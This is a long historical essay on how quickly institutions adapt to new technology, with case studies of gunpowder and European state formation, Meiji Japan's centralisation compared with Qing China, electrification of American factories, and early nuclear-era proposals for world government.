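Money alone does not explain the territorial state's advantage over the trading cities. In the fifteenth century, according to Abramson, Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France. Genoa had raised an army of 40,000 men as early as 1295. Hendrik Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), therefore looked for the territorial state's advantage in trade and diplomacy more than in battle. He argued that the revival of medieval trade produced three kinds of political unit, depending on who allied with whom. French kings allied with towns against the great lords. German towns got little help from the emperor and formed leagues, such as the Hansa in northern Europe. The Italian cities were strong enough to rule themselves.

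Spruyt argues that a king could make trade cheaper by imposing one coinage, one set of weights and measures, and one system of courts. This advantage came slowly, since France did not have uniform weights and measures until after the Revolution of 1789. He is more convincing about leagues, which had trouble getting their own members to cooperate. Abramson notes that the Hansa could at most expel a city that refused to pay, and could not compel all its members to join its war against Denmark in 1360. The Swabian League needed the consent of some forty city commissioners to manoeuvre on the battlefield, and in 1388 it lost to a smaller force at Döffingen.

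Foreign rulers found leagues such as the Hansa hard to deal with. English officials wanted to know which towns belonged to the Hansa and were therefore bound by its agreements, but the Hansa avoided giving them a full list. Territorial rulers preferred partners with clear borders and a single government that could keep its promises. Venice had both, and it survived as an independent city-state until 1797.

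Acharya and Lee (2018), in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*, suggest a more selfish reason for mutual recognition. If two rulers compete to govern the same people, each has to keep taxes low to attract them. Once the rulers agree on a border, each has a captive population and can raise taxes. Acharya and Lee therefore model the state system as a cartel. In their account, military change helps create the cartel, but such a cartel could in principle form without cannon.

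### The survival of small states

Abramson tested the military argument on European states from 1100 to 1790. He counts a political unit as a state if no foreign power occupies it and it can collect taxes, and he treats territories with the same executive as one state. If new weapons favoured large states, the typical state should have grown, but the median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly smaller than Malta. The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states account for that increase.

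Large states were also more likely to disappear. Among states that had lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. This relationship did not change noticeably when the new weapons arrived, which is harder to reconcile with the military revolution thesis than any of Abramson's other findings. His explanation is that small, rich states could hire soldiers and buy guns.

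Abramson thinks the growth of towns explains the political map better. He divides Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and estimates that doubling a square's urban population added about 0.4 to 0.9 of a state. Because independence might also have helped towns grow, he uses only the differences in urban population that follow from how well the temperature suited wheat. This method works if climate affected the number of states only through towns. That is debatable, since good harvests also enriched rural lords, but Abramson calculates that any separate effect would have to be fairly large to overturn the result. Tilly saw a similar pattern in the Europe of around the year 1000, long before cannon, and wrote that "where cities swarmed, sovereignty crumbled" (quoted in Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States*, 2018).

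Cederman and colleagues used the same border data as Abramson but reached a different conclusion. Abramson had not matched the borders with data on wars, so they added 346 wars between states. They also measured the probability that two randomly chosen places in Europe belonged to the same state, instead of the size of the typical state. That probability rose from 9 percent in 1490 to 23 percent in 1790.

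Both sets of results can be true. Suppose ten states each hold a tenth of a continent. One conquers four of its neighbours, and the remaining five each split into four. The continent now has 21 states, and the typical state is a quarter of its former size, but the probability that two places chosen at random share a government has risen from 10 to 26 percent. Europe changed in roughly this way. Great powers grew around the edges while Germany and much of Italy stayed in small pieces.

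Cederman and colleagues find that states, especially large ones, gained much more territory in wartime than in peacetime, and that earlier conquests predicted later ones. Small states were more likely to disappear during wars, but large ones were at greater risk in peacetime, partly because royal families merged their lands through marriage and inheritance. Prussia and Russia grew mostly through war, but France gained somewhat more land peacefully than by war between 1490 and 1790, and the Habsburgs acquired much of their early empire by marriage.

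### How much was due to gunpowder

This is good evidence that war enlarged the great powers, but weaker evidence about gunpowder's role, because Cederman and colleagues do not compare armies that had the new weapons with armies that lacked them. Rulers had been conquering their neighbours for thousands of years before gunpowder, and China had been a large bureaucratic empire for about a thousand years when gunpowder was invented there. *Violent Conflict and Political Development over the Long Run* (Dincecco and Wang, 2017) adds that war was very common in both China and Europe, but representative government flourished only in Europe. Neither war nor gunpowder alone can explain that difference.

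Cannon and the new fortresses probably made independence more expensive, which hurt castle lords and cities like Siena, and made revenue more important in war. A government's ability to pay depended on its trade, towns and tax system, which had causes other than gunpowder. Gunpowder looks like an important contributing cause of the territorial state, but nobody has shown that it was the main one. The case for its influence is stronger for the growth of the great powers than for the disappearance of the small states, most of which outlasted the changes that Roberts and Parker describe.

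### How long the change took

In Abramson's data, as Cederman and colleagues report, the number of states fell only 18 percent in three centuries, from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790. If about 25 were left in 1900, about four-fifths of the total decline came in the last 110 years. This fraction is approximate because the figures for 1790 and 1900 come from different counts, but the difference between them is so large that most of the decline still came after 1790.

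The number of states began to fall steeply during the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars. In 1803, a settlement after French victories abolished more than a hundred small German territories, and the Holy Roman Empire ended in 1806. The German Confederation that replaced it in 1815 had 39 members. Italian and German unification removed most of the remaining small states by 1871. By then, newer causes were contributing, including mass conscription and nationalism. Nationalism later broke up large states as well. After the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia collapsed, the probability that two places in Europe shared a government was 17 percent, down from more than 30 percent in the nineteenth century.

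The change took more than four hundred years, counting from the French siege guns of 1449. But its last stage, from the French Revolution to German unification, took about 80 years. By the definitions used here, that stage was revolutionary, while the three centuries before it were evolutionary in much of central Europe. By 1750 small states had a long record of surviving gunpowder, but an observer who expected that to continue for another hundred years or so would have been badly wrong.

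## Japan's change of institutions after 1868

In 1850 Japan was about as divided as the Holy Roman Empire had been. The shogun, its most powerful lord, directly ruled only about 15 percent of the country from Edo, now Tokyo. About 260 other lords each governed a domain with its own army, taxes and laws, and the emperor in Kyoto was a figurehead. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) argues that by Weber's definition this was a league of small political entities, not a single state. By 1890 the domains were gone, and Japan had a national army, a national land tax, compulsory schooling and a written constitution. This consolidation took about twenty years, compared with more than four hundred in Europe, which makes Japan the main counterexample to the claim that institutions cannot change fast.

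### From Perry's ships to the constitution

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships, two of them steamers, into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open up or risk war. Over the next five years the shogun's government signed treaties that opened ports, gave up Japan's right to set its own tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese law. Men from the southern domains of Satsuma and Choshu attacked foreigners, and Western warships bombarded both domains in 1863 and 1864.

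In 1868 Satsuma and Choshu, together with Saga and Tosa, overthrew the shogunate in the name of the young emperor Meiji. Their slogan had been "revere the emperor and expel the barbarians", but once in power they dropped the second half. In the Charter Oath of April 1868, the emperor promised to seek knowledge throughout the world.

The new leaders probably had no master plan. Samurai Archives' *Abolition of the han*, an entry in a history wiki, reports the historian Mark Ravina's view that in 1870 the leaders were still debating how to save the domains. In August 1871 they abolished the 261 remaining domains and replaced them with prefectures under officials from Tokyo. Mergers soon reduced the prefectures to about 75. Conscription and a new land tax followed in 1873. In 1876 the government ended the hereditary stipends of the samurai, the warrior class, and took away their right to carry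 swords. Samurai from Satsuma rebelled in 1877 and lost. The constitution of 1889 left sovereignty with the emperor but created an elected lower house, for which about 1 percent of the population could vote.

### Winning over or defeating the losers

The reformers dispossessed the lords in stages. *Life and Letters of Joseph Hardy Neesima*, an old biography, recounts that in 1869 the lords of the four victorious domains acknowledged the emperor's ownership of the land and surrendered their territories. The lesser lords followed. The government then appointed the lords governors of their former domains, so little changed in practice at first, but it could now dismiss them. According to *Prefectures, Power, and Centralization*, officials told 56 governors in a single afternoon in 1871 that the domains were being abolished. The governors lost their posts and had to live in Tokyo, far from their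 former soldiers. The planners had brought troops from Satsuma, Choshu and Tosa to the capital in case samurai took up arms.

No lord fought the abolition of the domains. The government had promised the lords generous stipends and taken over their domains' debts, which relieved lords whose domains had overspent on coastal defence since 1853. It later gave them titles in a new peerage, and the constitution gave the peers a chamber of parliament.

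The samurai were harder to satisfy, because there were far more of them. Their stipends consumed as much as half of state revenue, according to Samurai Archives. From 1873 the government offered to exchange stipends for bonds, and in 1876 made the exchange compulsory. *Samurai disestablished* reports that people with stipends of 1,000 yen or more a year received bonds worth 5 to 7.5 years' income at 5 percent interest, while people with smaller stipends received up to 14 years' income at no more than 7 percent. On these terms, the interest replaced from 25 percent of the old stipend, for large stipends exchanged at five years' income, to 98 percent, for small ones exchanged at the maximum terms. Samurai Archives, however, puts the losses at between 10 and 75 percent.

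These terms were easiest on the poorest samurai, but their stipends had been so small that even a large share of them was not much to live on. Former lords had the largest stipends, and the government had promised them generous treatment only five years earlier. Their experience fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that people who give up power cannot rely on being compensated.

In 1873 and 1874 peasants rose against the government's land tax, conscription and new schools, and some revolts of the 1870s involved as many as 100,000 farmers. In three prefectures, rumors spread that the government was extracting people's blood and sending it down the telegraph lines to blood-drinking foreigners. The government crushed the revolts and often executed the instigators, but it also made concessions. It cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 percent of the land's value in 1877 and reduced compulsory schooling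 from eight years to three in 1880.

Saigo Takamori, who had helped abolish the domains, led the Satsuma rebellion. Koyama and colleagues put the number of rebels at 80,000, though many histories give half that or fewer. An army made up largely of conscripted commoners defeated them, and no later samurai uprising threatened the government.

The emperor made these changes easier to accept. A lord who would never have submitted to the lord of Satsuma could surrender his land to the emperor without disgrace, and the reformers could present new rules as a return to an older order. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, the reformers converted the throne to a new purpose while displacing the domains.

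### China under similar pressure

Qing China faced similar weapons and seemed better prepared. It already had a central bureaucracy with officials chosen by examination, and it had no hereditary nobility like Japan's. Britain defeated it in 1842, eleven years before Perry reached Edo. But the Self-Strengthening Movement of 1861 to 1895 mostly bought or copied Western military technology, building arsenals and shipyards, and left institutions largely unchanged. China's first working railway, 14.5 kilometres long, lasted only until 1877, when the authorities tore it up amid local unrest.

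The Qing court turned to Japanese-style reform only in the 1900s, after Japan had defeated China in 1895 and foreign armies had invaded again in 1900. One of the reforms created provincial assemblies, which helped overthrow the dynasty in 1911 and 1912. The court's earlier reluctance to share power with the provinces therefore looks like a sound judgement of its own interests.

Ordinary people in both countries resisted reform, so popular attitudes alone do not explain the difference. Koyama and colleagues attribute it to the countries' sizes and the number of fronts where each faced attack. In their model, a country is a line that enemies can attack from one end or both. The government builds strength at a base, but this strength fades with distance from the base, and its cost rises with the square of the amount built. If too much of the line is undefended, people there revolt and the government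 falls.

In the numerical example, Japan has a length of 2 and China a length of 18. Each unit of length yields 10 in tax, and each government has a fixed cost of 10. If two governments share Japan, each collects 10 and has nothing left for defence, which does not matter until a serious threat appears. A single government collects 20 and can survive threats at both ends about four times as large as those that would bankrupt two separate governments.

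China has 170 left after its fixed cost. If it faces a threat of size 20 at one end, it can defend that frontier from a nearby base for about 34. If an equal threat appears at the other end, the base has to move to the middle, and defending both ends from there costs about 760. Two governments, each guarding one end, could defend them for about 34 each. Threats from both sides therefore favour unity in a small country and decentralisation in a large one.

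In the model, a government can reform only if it has some strength everywhere in its territory, as the government of a united Japan already does. In the Chinese example, each government's strength runs out less than a third of the way across its half of the country. Each would have to spend resources extending its reach before it could reform, and officials who doubted the benefits would disagree about whether to try.

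The history fits the model fairly well. Russia was pressing China by land while Western navies threatened its coast, and in 1874 senior officials argued over which frontier to defend first. The court had let provinces raise their own armies and taxes to put down the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, and it never fully took those powers back. Korea and Vietnam, which in the model are too small to defend themselves, lost their independence. But Siam stayed independent with fewer people than Korea, partly because Britain and France found it a useful buffer.

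Koyama and colleagues designed the model to explain these cases and did not test it statistically on others. The model also treats revolt as a result of failing to stop foreign attack, but the Taiping Rebellion had domestic causes too and would have weakened China even without a second front. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot predict which Japanese faction would win or whether its reforms would succeed. The model is most useful for explaining why Japanese leaders agreed on the need for a central government more readily than Chinese leaders agreed on reform.

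### Translation and the delay before industry

Japan's new institutions did not bring industrial success at once. From 1868 to 1883 manufactured goods made up about a quarter of exports, with no upward trend. By 1896 their share had risen to around 60 percent. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) argues that the rise could not begin until Japanese entrepreneurs could read about Western technology in their own language.

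Juhász and colleagues searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages and found that in 1870, 84 percent were in English, French, German or Italian. Japanese had no words for many of the things these books described, and readers would have been confused if every translator had invented different ones. An institute set up by the shogunate published an English-Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger dictionary followed in 1871. Translators built new terms from familiar Chinese characters, such as *denshin* ("electric message") for telegraph. Japanese gained about 100 new words a year before the 1860s and more than 1,000 a year after the larger dictionary appeared. Government employees made up 74 percent of the translators of technical books whom Juhász and colleagues could identify between 1870 and 1885. Japan's national library holds 706 technical books in Japanese published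 by 1880 and 2,823 published by 1890.

To see whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues scored how much each industry could learn from British technology by comparing the wording of 460 technical manuals and excerpts, all in English, with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Manuals on textile yarn shared much of their vocabulary with the patents, while manuals on charcoal shared little. They then compared the scores with export growth between the early 1880s and the late 1900s. In Japan, industries that scored one standard deviation higher increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster, and their estimated productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster.

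Countries where people spoke one of the four languages with many technical books showed a similar but weaker pattern, and other countries on average showed the reverse. At first, Japan resembled these other countries. From 1875 to 1880, its exports grew more slowly in the industries where there was the most to learn. The relationship was clearly positive only over the longer period from 1875 to 1895.

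This reversal is the best evidence in the study, because traits that Japan had all along, such as its geography, cannot explain it. But other changes in the 1880s might explain it. Children who had entered the new schools were reaching working age, and Japan acquired a central bank in 1882. Literate workers and better credit could have helped textile mills more than charcoal burners. The Japanese result is also based on only 71 industries, and the patent score accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in their export growth. Juhász and colleagues regard technical books as necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient. China went from about 1,000 technical books in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but its growth picked up only after 1976.

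The land tax helped pay for the translators, the schools and some 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers. By 1884 Japan was collecting about eight times as much tax per head as China. Education took 11 percent of Japan's budget in 1880, and the same spending per head would have used up almost all of China's revenue. In *Asia's Little Divergence*, Sng and Moriguchi trace China's low taxes to its size, because a ruler who could not watch distant officials closely had to keep taxes low to prevent them from taking too much from taxpayers.

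Investors also seem to have cared more about revenue than about political reform. Juhász and colleagues cite a study by Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, which found that most Meiji reforms, including the constitution, produced no significant market response, while the land tax and the gold standard did. The market response shows what lenders thought would affect repayment, but it is weak evidence of how the constitution changed Japanese politics.

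### What survived, and why the change was fast

By the definitions used here, the change was revolutionary. A territorial state replaced a league of domains within four years of the shogunate's fall, and a conscript army replaced a hereditary warrior class soon afterwards. Japan is also an exception to the premise that a technology changes a society only as far as people there use it. Foreign steam warships transformed Japanese government when Japan had very few of its own.

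However, the break with the shogunate was less sharp than the dates suggest. A review of Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence* praises the book for explaining how achievements under the shogunate laid many of the foundations for the Meiji changes. The shogunate had begun to build a modern navy and had approved plans for a railway, and the new government adapted the local administration it inherited.

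Norms changed more slowly than laws. The early reformer Sakuma Shozan had called for "Eastern morality, Western technology". Schooling became compulsory in 1872, but in 1879 only 58 percent of boys and 23 percent of girls attended. The civil code of 1898 gave household heads legal authority over their relatives' marriages, extending a samurai family pattern to everyone. Men from Satsuma and Choshu still dominated the cabinet at the end of the century.

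The central state became much stronger and largely set the terms on which Japan adopted foreign technology, as we would expect from the continuity argument. But the domains also had a good claim to be states, since they had armies, taxes and laws, and none of them survived.

The speed of the change probably depended on a foreign threat that every faction took seriously, a country compact enough to govern from one centre, foreign models to copy, and enough money and soldiers to deal with those who lost out. With only one such case, nobody can say which of these conditions were essential. China had the threat and could study the same models, so those two were not enough. It also had an emperor, but he headed the old order, so reformers could not use him against it as the Japanese had used theirs against the shogun. By the mid-1860s, both the shogunate and its enemies wanted a central government,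 and they fought the civil war of 1868 largely over who would run it.

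## Electric power in American factories, 1880 to 1930

American factories took almost twice as long to get half their power from electric motors as Japan took to replace its system of government, which was about twenty years. People who expect new technologies to change the economy slowly often cite this case, mostly because of the economic historian Paul David. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about the dynamo, or electric generator. In 1900 power stations were about twenty years old, as the microprocessor was in 1990, but motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power and only 3 percent of American homes had electric light.

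### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the 1870s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned a metal shaft, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. Other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above, and fires could spread through the same holes. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only one machine was in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room. Between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power went into turning the shafts.

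Manufacturers began using electric motors in 1883, at first putting a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts, and another drove 500. The mill could now use power from a dam some distance upriver, but the factory floor stayed as it was.

In the 1890s some owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors for about 40 shops. With this "group drive", an owner could stop one group while the others kept running, or put shops in separate wings, but the machines within each shop still had to line up along a shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. Because fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, this typically saved less than 1 percent of total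 costs.

With unit drive, the third arrangement, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Engineers could put machines anywhere a wire could reach, in the order the work passed through them. There was room overhead for travelling cranes, lamps and skylights. Owners had built factories several storeys high partly to keep many machines close to one engine, and the buildings had to be strong enough to support the shafting. Without shafts, they could build light, single-storey plants where materials moved in a line.

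By 1901 engineers were reporting that driving machines with electric motors often raised a factory's output by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Francis Crocker, the professor who summarised these reports, had co-founded a company that made motors, so he may have heard mostly about the successes. But some buyers were just as enthusiastic. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

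### How long the change took

The shares of factory power in this table come from horsepower figures in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, which also has the two productivity indices.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
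| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Thomas Edison opened his first central station in New York in 1882. Electric motors took 17 years from then to reach 5 percent of factory power, but only about 19 more to pass 50 percent. That puts the 50 percent mark in about 1918, about 36 years after the station opened, assuming the motors' share rose steadily between 1909 and 1919.

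As unit drive spread, horsepower figures increasingly exaggerated how much of the work motors were doing. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Unit drive became the most common arrangement only in the late 1910s and 1920s, around forty years after Edison's station opened.

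Even so, someone who started work in a steam-powered mill at fifteen in 1882 could have retired from an electric one in 1929. Production changed completely in that time, while the company and wage labour kept their basic form. By the definitions used here, electrification was revolutionary for the factory floor but evolutionary for the institutions around it.

### Why owners waited

David's main explanation is that many old factories were still worth running. Suppose a steam-powered factory that is already paid for can make a unit for $90. A new electric factory could make it for $70, plus $30 towards the cost of the building and machines. The owner of the old factory will keep it, because $90 is less than $100. A newcomer has to pay for a factory either way, and will choose electricity if a new steam-powered factory would cost $115 per unit ($90 plus $25 for the building and machines). The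 best electric plants therefore appeared first in expanding industries, such as tobacco, metal products and transport equipment.

Many other owners added group drive to their old buildings and kept much of the existing equipment. This added to their capital without raising output much, which helps explain why output per unit of capital kept falling until 1919.

A second cause was the price of electricity. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. Steam turbines and long-distance transmission then made central stations cheaper, and rates fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917. By 1919, utilities supplied 57 percent of factories' motor capacity. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that political changes had largely freed utilities from regulation by town governments, so they could attract investment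 and build regional networks. New York and Wisconsin, for example, had put their utilities under state commissions in 1907. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electric company, had been calling for state regulation since 1898.

Skills were also scarce, because few architects and engineers knew how to design a factory around unit drive, and those who did had mostly learned by building one. David notes that the firms building factories were small and their staff moved between firms, so competitors soon benefited from any learning a firm had paid for. Some utilities tried to help. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free.

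The machines also needed further development, so a factory owner in 1890 could not have bought the equipment of a 1925 factory. The cheapest and simplest motors ran on alternating current, but their speed was hard to vary. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers adapted 30 percent of their products for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor only as a trend.

Finally, manufacturers had to reorganise work. A faster flow of materials was useful only if managers reassigned jobs to match it. According to David and Wright, electrified plants were vulnerable to disruption, which made reliable, long-serving employees more valuable. They add that unit drive gave individual workers more scope to specialise and use their own judgement.

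Of these causes, only the need to reorganise work was mainly institutional, since it involved a firm's rules about hiring and who does which job. The price of electricity was partly institutional, because it depended on who regulated the utilities. The shortage of skills came mostly from inexperience, though better technical training might have eased it. The long life of old factories and the unsuitable machines were not institutional causes.

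The case is therefore good evidence that people adopt technologies slowly, but weaker evidence that institutions are the reason. New York and Wisconsin had set up their commissions before motors supplied a quarter of factory power. David and Devine also attribute little of the delay to organised opposition. A technology that did not require new buildings might spread much faster through the same institutions, which matters when using this case to predict the pace of AI.

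### The surge of the 1920s

Between 1919 and 1929, American manufacturing output rose 64 percent while hours worked fell by about 5 percent. Economists usually measure such gains by the growth of total factor productivity, which is the growth of output minus the growth of inputs, each weighted by its share of costs. If output grows 5 percent, labour 2 percent with a weight of 0.7, and capital 4 percent with a weight of 0.3, productivity grows 5 − (0.7 × 2) − (0.3 × 4) = 2.4 percent. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, and then more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

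Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the surge was not due to a few inventions in particular industries. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital. David found that the growth of motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in productivity. This estimate may overstate the effect of motors, because an industry that was doing well for other reasons would have built new factories, and new factories in the 1920s were usually electric.

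David and Wright think electrification is only part of the explanation. In the decade before 1914, more than a million immigrants arrived each year, but the war and then new laws stopped most immigration. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully, and workers changed jobs less often. On this view, the size of the surge depended partly on a political decision about immigration that had little to do with electricity.

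Management was changing as well. Devine cites the historian Alfred Chandler, who credited large firms run by salaried managers with much of the improvement after the war. In the early 1920s Henry Ford bought into mining, shipping and railways, and within five years cut the time from ore in the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Electric motors helped with this sort of production, but Ford also had to control his suppliers.

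Other evidence challenges the timing. In *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), the economic historian Alexander Field argued that productivity in the economy as a whole grew faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s, when the gains were concentrated in manufacturing. And if the engineers' reports of 1901 were roughly right, early adopters gained long before the 1920s. If factories with 5 percent of the country's output had each raised production by 25 percent, total output would have risen by only 1.25 percent, which would hardly be noticeable over a decade. Each electric factory may thus have paid off fairly soon, and the delay may have come from their slow spread. This is difficult to check because the loss of census records has made the gains hard to quantify, as *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) notes.

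David's comparison with computers held up at first. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, a few years after his paper, but it slowed again about a decade later. By contrast, David and Wright see the 1920s as the start of an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. David (1989) had warned that the analogy would have many limitations if taken very literally.

### The productivity J-curve

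Some of the delay may have been a measurement error. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology must invest in things that accountants seldom record as assets, such as new procedures and trained staff. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that official statistics include the hours spent on this investment but not the value of the assets it creates, so productivity looks lower than it is. Later, those assets help produce goods that the statistics do include, and productivity seems to grow faster than it does. On a graph, the error first dips and then rises, like a J.

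A hypothetical factory has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. One year, 10 of them plan a new layout instead of making goods. Output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls 10 percent, because the measure leaves out the plan, which cost the equivalent of 10 units. The next year, all 100 return to production and make 112 units, so measured productivity rises 24 percent. But if the plan must earn 2 units a year to cover interest and wear, as a machine would, those 2 units are a return on the investment, and productivity is really up 10 percent from where it started. If the factory later spends a steady amount on planning every year, the errors from ignoring new plans and ignoring the return on old ones cancel out.

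Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a company at $3 million more for every extra $1 million of computers, the method attributes the other $2 million to adjustment costs and to unrecorded assets that come with the computers. After adjusting for the assets that go with software and computer hardware, they put American total factor productivity 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. However, share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so the method may count some of their effect as hidden investment.

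Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention electrification as a precedent, citing David on how factories took a generation to reinvent their layout, but their estimates concern computers. Output per hour in American factories was higher at the end of each decade than at the start, so if electrification had a J-curve, it appeared as slow growth rather than a fall. Slow growth could equally mean that a technology's large benefits are still to come or that the technology is disappointing. To tell which, economists would need direct evidence of the investment, such as how much time engineers and managers spent redesigning factories.

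## Nuclear weapons and the forecast that states would end

American factories took decades to adopt the electric motor, but the atomic bomb went from its first test to the destruction of Hiroshima in three weeks, between 16 July and 6 August 1945. Within months, prominent scientists and writers had concluded that a world of separate sovereign states could not survive the bomb, and they called for a world government. No world government formed, and the United Nations, which had 51 member states in 1945, has 193 today.

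### The case for world government

Part of the case predated the bomb: in *The Anatomy of Peace*, published two months before Hiroshima, the journalist Emery Reves argued that wars happen between groups that recognise no higher authority, and stop when those groups come under a common law. In August 1945, Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, declared national sovereignty obsolete. That November, in *The Atlantic*, Albert Einstein proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government that would receive the secret of the bomb and have authority over all military matters.

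Their reasoning was roughly as follows. No defence against the bomb existed, and other countries would soon be able to build it. Sovereign states had always gone to war sooner or later. A treaty banning the bomb would not help much, because states at war would start building it again. So people would be safe only if states gave up the power to make war.

The American, British and Canadian leaders accepted much of this in a joint declaration of November 1945. They said that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression, and that only preventing war would give complete protection. But they asked for a United Nations commission, which was far less than a world government.

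Advocates of world government expected a revolution in institutions because they assumed that states would go on fighting as before. This was the weakest step in their argument, since the old institutions might last if leaders became more cautious.

### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious official proposal grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* attributes mainly to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented this American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) contains his full speech.

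Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium and thorium. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. This would make inspection easier because nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous atomic plant, so inspectors who found one would not need to work out what it was for.

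The authority's plants would be spread around the world, so a government might seize one. Baruch thought a country starting from nothing would need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a plant might need only twelve months. Punishment therefore had to be quick, and he insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He left the penalties to negotiation.

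The two sides disagreed most about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Five days after the American proposal, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months, as Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021) recounts. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, notes that American forces were demobilising while Soviet troops remained in Europe, so Washington did not want to give up the bomb without controls. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb.

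Stalin made a small concession in November by approving a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, though only within the Security Council system. On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

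Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway writes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb by August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew Truman would not give up his. In Tsebelis's terms, both governments were veto players, and there may have been no agreement that both preferred to an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

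### Herz and the state's hard shell

John Herz, a political scientist who had fled Nazi Germany, argued in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957) that the state itself was in decline. He reasoned that, in the long run, people accept the authority of whatever organisation can protect them. In the Middle Ages this was often a castle or a walled town. Once gunpowder could breach these walls, the territorial state replaced them with armies and fortresses at its frontiers. Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, explains that Herz called this outer defence the state's "hard shell". Behind it, a ruler could compel his subjects, and outsiders could compel him only by winning a war.

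Herz thought the shell had been weakening for some time. A blockade could starve a country without an invasion, propaganda could turn its people against their government, and aircraft could fly over its armies. He quoted Benjamin Franklin, who watched a balloon rise over Paris in 1783 and asked what prince could afford enough troops to guard his whole country against ten thousand men descending from the clouds. Nuclear weapons bypassed the shell altogether, because even the strongest state could now lose its cities without losing a battle at its border. Herz concluded that the state's role as the "basic protective unit" had become doubtful.

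He did not think deterrence could restore it. Each side might want to avoid a suicidal war, but neither could be sure that the other was rational. Each therefore had to guess what the other believed about its beliefs, and so on without end, which made sane calculation impossible.

Eleven years later Herz (1968), in *The Territorial State Revisited*, withdrew much of this and called the earlier essay somewhat rash. He now saw signs of a "new territoriality". One reason was that intercontinental missiles had made the superpowers' bases on their allies' soil, which had blurred the borders between states in the 1950s, less important. He also cited nationalism in the former colonies, whose people were attached to their new independence, and the mutual fear that had made nuclear weapons almost unusable. But he suspected that it was almost too late for the new territoriality, and thought the alternative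 was "genuine, raw chaos", with no world government to replace the state.

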